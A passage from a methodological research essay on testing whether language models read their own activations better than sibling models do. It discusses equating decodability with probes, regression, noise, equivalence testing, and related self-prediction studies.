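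The researcher can measure the selected material again, using probes fitted to other texts, to see how much of the lead remains, and then tighten the selection. In this example, the true lead would be zero among properties where B appeared 3.75 points ahead. The final check needs another new set of texts, because each round of selection can favor chance results.

Even perfect matching can leave unrepresentative material. If A usually represents properties much better than B, the properties on which they tie are ones that A represents unusually badly or B unusually well, so the readers' results on them may not apply to the rest. Selection can also leave very little to test. Ashuach and colleagues selected questions for disagreement between models, not for matched information, and one pair of models disagreed on only 142 of about 1,000 questions in GSM1K. With so few questions, an AUC from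 guessing has a standard deviation of at least 0.05, larger than most of the leads they found on factual questions. It would help to report what share of the material was kept after matching and how it differs from what was dropped.

Matching layers keeps all the questions, but there are only a few dozen layers to choose from, and they differ in more than decodability. In one test in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, a reader did best on activations from the middle to late layers of Qwen3-4B, so changing B's layer could well close a gap in decodability. But A would then be reading, for example, its own layer 15 and B's layer 22, and might read one depth better than the other. Li and colleagues found that a trained reader's descriptions kept about 75% of their tokens when the question named the wrong layer. The layer named in the question therefore matters little, but vectors from different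 depths may still differ in how easy they are to read. Training the reader on both depths from both sources would reduce this problem.

### Adjusting for probe loss in a regression

Regression keeps all the texts and tries to remove the effect of decodability statistically. For each text and source, the researcher records the loss of a probe that never saw that text in training. A logistic regression then predicts whether the reader answers correctly:

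log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × reader + *b*₂ × source + *b*₃ × own + *b*₄ × loss + *b*₅ × reader × loss

Here "own" is 1 when a model reads its own activations and 0 otherwise, so *b*₃ measures the match effect.

In a crossed design, the last term, the interaction between reader and loss, is the important one. Readers A and B receive the same vector for each text, so the probe loss is the same for both. Adding loss with a single slope therefore mainly changes the source effect, and in an ordinary linear regression it wouldn't change the match effect at all. The interaction does change the match effect, because it allows a strong reader to gain more than a weak one from an informative vector, and so it addresses the false match effect described above. With only one reader, "own" and "source" are the same variable, so the comparison relies entirely on the adjustment for loss to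 account for differences in information.

Noise in the probe loss causes much the same problem in regression as in matching. It flattens the estimated slope, so the regression removes too little of the difference between the sources, and the rest is counted as a self-advantage. Averaging the loss over several probes, each fitted to a different sample of texts, reduces the noise.

The regression also needs texts of similar difficulty from both sources. If nearly all of A's losses are low and nearly all of B's are high, a reader's performance on difficult vectors from A can only be estimated by extending a straight line beyond the data. The coefficient will still look precise. A plot of the two loss distributions would show the lack of overlap, and the researcher could then restrict the analysis to the range they share. This brings back the problem of unusual material, but makes it visible.

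### Degrading the more decodable source

Another option is to degrade A's activations until a newly fitted probe does no better on them than on B's. The equal-loss round trip from the previous section is one version, designed for activations that have passed through an alignment map. For a single property, adding noise along the probe's direction is simpler.

The amount of noise needed can be large. Suppose the probe's scores for "yes" and "no" texts follow two normal distributions with the same spread and different averages. The probe's accuracy is then Φ(*t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *t* is half the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to *t* = 1.28, and 75% to *t* = 0.67. Lowering the accuracy from 90% to 75% therefore means increasing the standard deviation by a factor of 1.9 and the variance by a factor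 of 3.6. The added noise must have 2.6 times the activations' original variance within each class along the probe's direction.

If the readers convert the same shares as before, the example should come out like this:

| | A's activations, degraded | B's activations | Own minus other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 75% | 75% | – |
| Reader A | 68.75% | 65% | +3.75 |
| Reader B | 65% | 68% | +3 |

Reader A's gap shrinks from 15 points to 3.75, and reader B now reads its own activations better than its sibling's. The match effect falls from 4.5 points to 3.4 because both readers have less information to use.

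These are predictions, and a reader may do much worse unless its training includes degraded vectors, as with the round trip. The probe has an easier task because the researcher refits it to the noisy vectors. Another remedy is to add a comparable amount of noise to B's activations in directions that don't affect the probe, so that both sources are equally unfamiliar to the reader. The researcher should then fit a new probe to confirm that accuracy on B is still 75%.

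Choosing the noise by its length alone would be wrong because, as Ferrara points out, random perturbations of equal length are not equally damaging. That study tried to match the disruption instead, but succeeded for only one of the eight models. In a comparison of siblings, the target is a level of probe accuracy, and noise of any size is acceptable if it brings the probe to that level.

Instead of adding noise, the researcher can project A's activations onto fewer and fewer directions until a new probe's accuracy falls to 75%. Removing only the original probe's direction could remove too much information, or too little if other directions encode the same property. The projected vectors can also differ from the activations the reader usually receives, because they all lack the same directions.

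### Training the same content into both models

The remaining option is to create the content. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* did this with 20 secret words, and each of the four original models had a sibling for every word. A similar set could be used to compare A and B, although the published experiment didn't test every reader on every source.

This method has to deal with prior knowledge. If reader A has had the same training as the source, it can name the secret word without reading any activations, but without that training it is not quite the same model as the source. A reasonable compromise is to train 20 copies of A, each with a different secret word, and have the unmodified A read all of them. A reader that always names the same word will then be right about one copy in 20. Copies of B get the same 20 words, and the unmodified A and B each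 read both sets of copies.

Training two models the same way doesn't guarantee that the content will be equally decodable from their activations. Training on the same secret words moved the activations of Llama-3.3-70B much further than those of Gemma-3-12B. Torrielli and colleagues also found the secret word in descriptions about twice as often for some fine-tuned models as for others. The researcher could adjust the amount of fine-tuning until probes do equally well on both sets of activations, or add auxiliary heads that keep the content decodable.

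However, with only one copy per word, a probe could identify the copy from any trace of its training without detecting the word. The researcher would need to train several copies independently for each word and test the probe on copies that weren't used to train it. The researcher would also need to choose which token positions to measure. In the published experiment, the tokens before the user's prompt revealed the most about the secret word, so measuring only the last token could have missed much of that information.

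One disadvantage is that A and B have changed. A good result would show how well they read content recently trained into copies of them, which may differ from how well they read what they learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning might also make the content unusually prominent, which would let both readers find it easily and hide a real difference between them.

For two existing models, matching whole properties is probably the best starting point because it leaves the models and their activations unchanged. Degradation is a useful check because it keeps the questions that matching discards. If the match effect is 4 points with matching but zero with degradation, the researcher should investigate the discarded questions and the effect of the noise before drawing conclusions about introspection.

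### Showing that the sources are equal

If the probes' scores don't differ significantly after equating, that doesn't show the sources are equal. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains, a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Suppose, with invented figures, that probes score 82% on A and 81% on B, and that the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points. The difference isn't significant, but its 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9 points, so A could still be 3 points ahead.

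An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof, so the data have to show that the sources are close. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and tests whether A's lead is below 2 and whether it is above −2. Both tests have to succeed. At the usual 5% level, they do when the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end. Here the interval is −1.5 to 3.5, so the researcher can't claim equality. With a standard error of 0.5, the interval would be 0.2 to 1.8, and the sources would count as equal even though a standard test would find the difference just significant.

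The margin should depend on the size of the self-advantage the researcher hopes to interpret. If readers achieve about 70% of the probe's above-chance accuracy, a 2-point difference between probes could produce a 1.4-point gap in a single reader's accuracy. That would be acceptable when studying a 10-point self-advantage but not a 2-point one. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) is a precedent for setting a margin from known variation. It compares linear probes with more powerful ones across ten models and sets the margin at 0.03, twice its tolerance for differences between a model's best layers.

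Each measure used for equating, including control accuracy and the results from more powerful probes, needs its own test. Because all the tests must pass to support the claim of equality, no correction for multiple tests is needed. But each added test raises the chance that at least one fails, so the experiment needs more data.

The number of training runs can matter more than the number of test items. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed a comparison of two methods for training image models. The methods' AUCs were within 0.006 of each other, but with two runs per method the test couldn't establish equivalence within 0.01. They estimate that the test had about a 3% chance of doing so, and that it would have needed twelve runs per method for an 80% chance, even if the two methods were identical.

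Their model explains why more test items wouldn't have been enough. If each training run has its own independent test sample, the variance of the measured difference is

(σ_A² + *v*_A)/*n*_A + (σ_B² + *v*_B)/*n*_B

where *n* is the number of runs for each method, σ² is the variance between runs and *v* is the variance from the limited number of test items. A larger test set reduces *v* but not σ². As a rough guide, if every result has standard deviation *s* and the margin is δ, an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two identical sources takes about 17*s*²/δ² runs for each. With *s* = 1 point and a margin of 2, that is four or five, and somewhat more after allowing for the uncertainty in *s* itself.

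Linear probes take little compute to retrain, so a researcher can refit them to dozens of different samples of texts. The variation between fits comes mainly from the choice of training texts, because the probes' loss is convex and a new random seed hardly matters. Retraining a language-model reader takes much more compute.

Ferrara's experiment shows that an equivalence test can be very precise when nothing needs to be retrained. Using 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an intervention, it showed that any advantage in detecting the intervention was below 0.15 percentage points of AUC. This is a much stronger result than failing to find an advantage, although it only covers the models and interventions tested.

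### Training the readers and calculating intervals

Even if the activations carry equal information, the comparison is unfair when a reader has been trained on only one source, so each reader should see the same number of training examples from A and B, with the same questions, mixed throughout training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* shows the risk of training in sequence, though with tasks instead of sources. When a reader trained on topics and gists was then trained on factual questions, its BERTScore on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. A reader trained on all the tasks together scored 0.314 on the original tasks and did nearly as well on the factual questions as the reader trained in sequence (0.361, compared with 0.366).

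If the activations need an adapter, the researcher should use one for both sources, including the reader's own. The researcher should also decide when to stop training using a validation set with equal numbers of texts from A and B. Stopping when reader A does best on its own activations would bias the comparison in their favour.

Using one trained reader for both sources also has a statistical benefit. Some training runs produce a better reader than others, and if the improvement is the same on both sources, it cancels when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. Only the variation in how much a run favours A over B remains. Training a separate reader for each source would add all of the variation between runs to the comparison.

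Published error bars often leave this variation out. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports standard deviations in its main tables, but they describe differences between test questions. It also reports a validation loss of 1.8428 ± 0.0012 over five repeats of the second stage of training. That average is very stable, but it doesn't show how much the difference between two readers, or between two sources, would vary across repeats.

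A bootstrap can combine both kinds of variation. For each of several thousand repetitions, the researcher would:

- draw the training runs of reader A at random with replacement, and do the same for reader B
- draw the test texts with replacement, using the same draw for all four pairings and for the probes
- recalculate the probe accuracies, the shares, and the source and match effects

The middle 90% of the resulting values gives an interval for each effect. Questions about the same text should stay together in the draw, since their errors are related. If the researcher chose the properties by matching, each repetition should refit the probes and match again, because a slightly different sample would have led to a different selection.

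Two runs per reader are too few for this. Half the draws for each reader would contain the same run twice, and the interval would probably be too narrow. Knopov and Shvai's simulations support their formula for planning the number of runs from about five per method upwards, so about five would be a sensible minimum here too. Adding runs doesn't show whether the chosen texts happen to suit A better than B. Resampling the texts gives some idea of that uncertainty, but testing whether the result holds for other kinds of text requires a second dataset.

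## Can equating remove a real advantage or leave a false one?

Equating can remove a difference in decodability that is part of what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose training has made model A's confidence in its answers easier to read from its activations than its sibling B's. Reader A will then report A's confidence more accurately than B's, partly because of how A stores it. Degrading A's activations until probes do equally well on both models overcorrects, because it removes that part of the advantage. Equating can also undercorrect if probes score the same on both models but A's activations still suit reader A better for some other reason. The researcher then mistakes the remaining gap for special access.

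### Confounders and mediators

In causal inference, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, while a mediator is a factor through which the cause affects the outcome. If doctors give a drug mostly to mildly ill patients, severity is a confounder, and a fair comparison has to adjust for it. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure could make a good drug look useless.

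Decodability can be a confounder or a mediator in a reader-fixed experiment, and the scores look the same in both cases. A may encode most properties more clearly than B, including the topic of a text, because it is larger or trained for longer. That difference has nothing to do with A's access to itself, so the researcher should adjust for decodability. But if A's activations became clearer because its developers trained it to report on itself, decodability is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect of that training. Such changes seem possible, since *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning moved a reported feature to earlier layers, where the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words could reach it.

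Training a reader usually leaves the source unchanged, so any clarity that equating removes must come from the source's own earlier training.

Probes can help to separate general clarity from clarity about the model itself. In this invented example, the researcher probes both models for a neutral property and for the source's own confidence:

| Property | Probe on A | Probe on B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
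| Topic of the text | 92% | 84% | 8 |
| Source's own confidence | 88% | 72% | 16 |

A's lead of 8 points on topic suggests that it encodes things more clearly in general. The extra 8 points on confidence might come from the way A stores information about itself, though B's confidence could also be harder to predict from the text. The researcher would need several neutral properties, matched for difficulty, to be reasonably sure. The comparison would be clearest if B were a checkpoint of A from just before the self-report training, because little else would differ between them.

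However, clear storage helps every reader. If B can read A's confidence as easily as A can, then in a crossed design the clear storage contributes to the source effect and need not change the match effect. The objection to equating is therefore strongest in a reader-fixed experiment. It is weaker if "special access" means that A gets more from its own activations than an equally skilled outsider does.

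### Why both gaps are worth reporting

An auditor who wants to know how much accuracy reader A loses, for any reason, when it reads a sibling's activations instead of its own needs the unadjusted gap. The adjusted gap is for researchers testing whether anything beyond decodability favours A's own activations.

The adjusted gap also depends on the probe accuracy at which the researcher equates the sources. In the previous section's main example, degrading A's activations to B's probe accuracy of 75% reduced reader A's gap from 15 points to 3.75. If B's activations could instead be raised to A's 90%, which is 40 points above chance, and reader A's shares stayed at 0.75 and 0.60, the gap would be 0.15 × 40, or 6 points. Decodability therefore accounts for 11.25 of the original 15 points in the first case and 9 in the second. Both figures are valid, so a report should state the probe accuracy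 used for equating along with the gap.

Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce bias. Suppose the researcher equates the sources by keeping difficult texts for A and unusually clear ones for B. If clear texts help the reader in ways the probe doesn't measure, they favor B and the adjusted gap is too small. Using the same texts for both sources avoids this.

### Equal probe scores and unequal fit

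Undercorrection can occur even when the probes agree perfectly. Suppose that A and B each store a yes/no property along a single direction, with the same separation between "yes" and "no" texts and the same noise in every direction. As in the degradation example, a new linear probe has an accuracy of Φ(*t*), with the same *t* for both models. Reader A has learned to look only along A's direction. If B's direction is at an angle θ to it, only a fraction cos θ of B's separation is visible to reader A, whose accuracy on B is

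Φ(*t* cos θ)

With *t* = 1.28 and θ = 60°, the results are as follows:

| | A's activations | B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| New linear probe | 90% | 90% |
| Reader A | 90% | 74% |
| Reader B | 74% | 90% |

Decodability is equal, the readers are equally good, and there is no source effect. The match effect is still 16 points, all of it due to the angle between the two directions. Rotating B's activations so that B's direction lines up with A's would raise reader A to 90% on both models' activations. A crossed design removes differences between sources and between readers, but it can't distinguish special access from compatibility, because both depend on which reader is paired with which source.

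Equating can also leave differences in how strongly the models store the property. A probe can compensate for a weak signal with larger weights, provided the noise along that direction is proportionally small. Suppose the signal and the noise along the property's direction both have size 1 in A and 0.1 in B. A probe is right 84% of the time on each. If a reader adds its own error of size 0.2 whichever direction it reads, its accuracy is Φ(1/√1.04), or about 84%, on A and Φ(0.1/√0.05), or 67%, on B. Both readers would be less accurate on B, so this would mostly appear as a source effect in a crossed design, but as a 17-point self-advantage in a reader-fixed experiment.

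Equating linear decodability can also miss nonlinear content. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that reports tampering whenever an activation is unusually long. Length is easy to calculate, but if long and short vectors have the same average, a logistic probe gets no usable information about it. Two siblings could therefore have equal linear decodability while only one encodes a property in the length of its vectors. More powerful probes would detect this difference, but no finite set of probes can rule out every other one.

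Researchers can test whether compatibility explains the match effect by applying alignment maps and measuring the effect again. If the effect disappears, compatibility was probably enough to explain it. If it remains, the map may have been too simple, so it makes sense to try more flexible maps and check whether the effect keeps shrinking.

### Is compatibility a form of access?

Singh and colleagues would not count the 16-point advantage in the example as introspection. They attribute such advantages to the architecture, which can produce them even if the model has no distinct way of processing information about itself.

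Li and colleagues also credit the alignment between the reader's and the source's activations but, unlike Singh and colleagues, conclude that privileged access improves explanations. They treat alignment as a mediator through which a model benefits from reading itself, whereas for Singh and colleagues it works more like a confounder.

More data can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides expect alignment to help. Li and colleagues use "privileged access" to describe a practical benefit, since a model that starts out aligned with the source needs fewer labelled examples. But their usage makes privileged access a matter of degree and lets closely related models share it. Llama-3-8B read Llama-3.1-8B's activations about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, and it would be odd to say that one model had introspected on another. "Compatibility" seems a better name for an advantage that an alignment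 map can give to another model.

Singh and colleagues would not accept even an advantage that survived every alignment map as enough, because they also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own states instead of only using them. Sentiment analysis depends on a model's internal states, but nobody takes it to show that the model is examining its representation of sentiment. They compare this to reflection in programming, which lets a program obtain and act on descriptions of its own values instead of only using the values. Equating can't test for second-order computation because it changes how much information the reader can extract, not how the reader represents it.

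### A stricter comparison with outsiders

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection if it gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. Introspection doesn't have to be perfectly reliable under this definition.

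Comşa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which a report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Song and colleagues object that this is too easy to satisfy. Someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep and correctly concludes that they have a fever would be introspecting.

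The experiments concern temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. In the first, four GPT and Gemini models were asked to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, across actual temperatures from 0 to 2. In the second, models judged their own temperature no better than other models given the prompt and the sentence, and accuracy was no better than chance.

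Applied to self-reading, this standard requires reader A to beat methods that need less computation, as well as its sibling. In the previous section's main example, A was right 80% of the time on its own activations and B 74% of the time, but a linear probe was right 90% of the time. Once trained, a linear probe for a yes/no question about Llama-3.1-8B needs 4,096 multiplications per activation, while a reader of that size needs roughly 8 billion per token. Reader A would therefore fail the standard despite a positive match effect. Equating the sources wouldn't change this, because the comparison with the probe involves only A's activations.

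It isn't clear, though, whether a trained probe is a fair competitor. It depends on thousands of labelled activations, which might count as special knowledge, and Song and colleagues don't specify how to account for the work of training. Labelling the data and fitting the probe may be most of the work if a question is asked only once, but that work is negligible per answer if the question is asked a million times.

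*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with an observer who knows only the input and output texts. It defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model's internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it, but this observer can't reliably recover it. A sibling that receives A's activations knows far more than this observer, so A could have strict privileged access even if the match effect were zero.

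How much of the model's behavior the observer can sample also matters. According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices on behalf of imaginary people, using randomly drawn weights for attributes such as the features of a flat. The models' reports of these weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices, although the weights never appeared in training. An observer who saw only one conversation couldn't have known the weights, but one who could ask for many choices could have estimated them by regression, as the experimenters did.

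### Predicting behaviour without activations

Some tests of self-knowledge give the predictor text rather than activations and check whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than an outsider does. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes an influential positive result by Binder and colleagues, in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on examples of that behaviour did.

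In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to a wider range of behaviour. They look for unexpected responses to mostly real user prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. The predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then answers whether the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points.

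In the comparison, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained to predict themselves and each other. The two predictors of a given model learned from the same 23,944 examples. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, when tested on 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama.

This conflicts with Li and colleagues' experiment on hints, where the average self-advantage was 16 points. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest the effect may be fragile, or their more varied task may need more data, because a predictor has to learn the model's general tendencies before it can benefit from any private information. There may also have been little private information to use, because all four trained predictors came close to or at best matched Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and the question and had no training on the model it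 was predicting.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report an advantage for self-explanations. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

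(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The team then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations led to higher scores for all five model families, by between 1.7 points for Gemma 3 and 4.3 for GPT-5. Access to their own reasoning traces might have helped some models, but the Gemma models don't produce any and still had an advantage.

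These are percentage points of the possible improvement. Judging from the overall gains in the paper, the predictors were probably wrong about 30% of the time without an explanation, so the advantage is roughly 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy. The advantage could also arise without access to internal states. If a model generally treats age as important in heart disease, this will affect both its answers and its explanations. The other model apparently explained the answer as its own, so the explanation would reflect that model's criteria.

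The two studies are compatible because the outside predictor in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment was trained on thousands of examples of the other model's behaviour, while the outside explainer in Mayne and colleagues' experiment had no such training. An outside model may do worse at first because it hasn't seen how the other model behaves, and catch up once it has seen enough examples. Researchers could test this by repeating Mayne and colleagues' comparison with outside models that are trained on the reference model's answers and then asked to explain them.

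Decodability matching doesn't apply directly to either study, because no activation passes from a source to a reader. Each predictor or explainer computes its own activations from the text. A researcher could probe these activations for the behaviour in question, as Ashuach and colleagues did for correct answers. But if model A predicts itself better because its activations contain more information about what it will do, degrading them to the level of B's would remove the advantage being tested. It makes more sense to equate the text, the training examples and the difficulty of predicting each model, and use a crossed design to allow for differences in general skill.

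Reading activations well may not help with these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.8 an activation oracle for Gemma-3-27B. Claude's AUC for predicting the effect of an edit was 0.810 with the oracle and 0.814 without it. Natural language autoencoders didn't help either. Their descriptions often mentioned the edited feature or the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.
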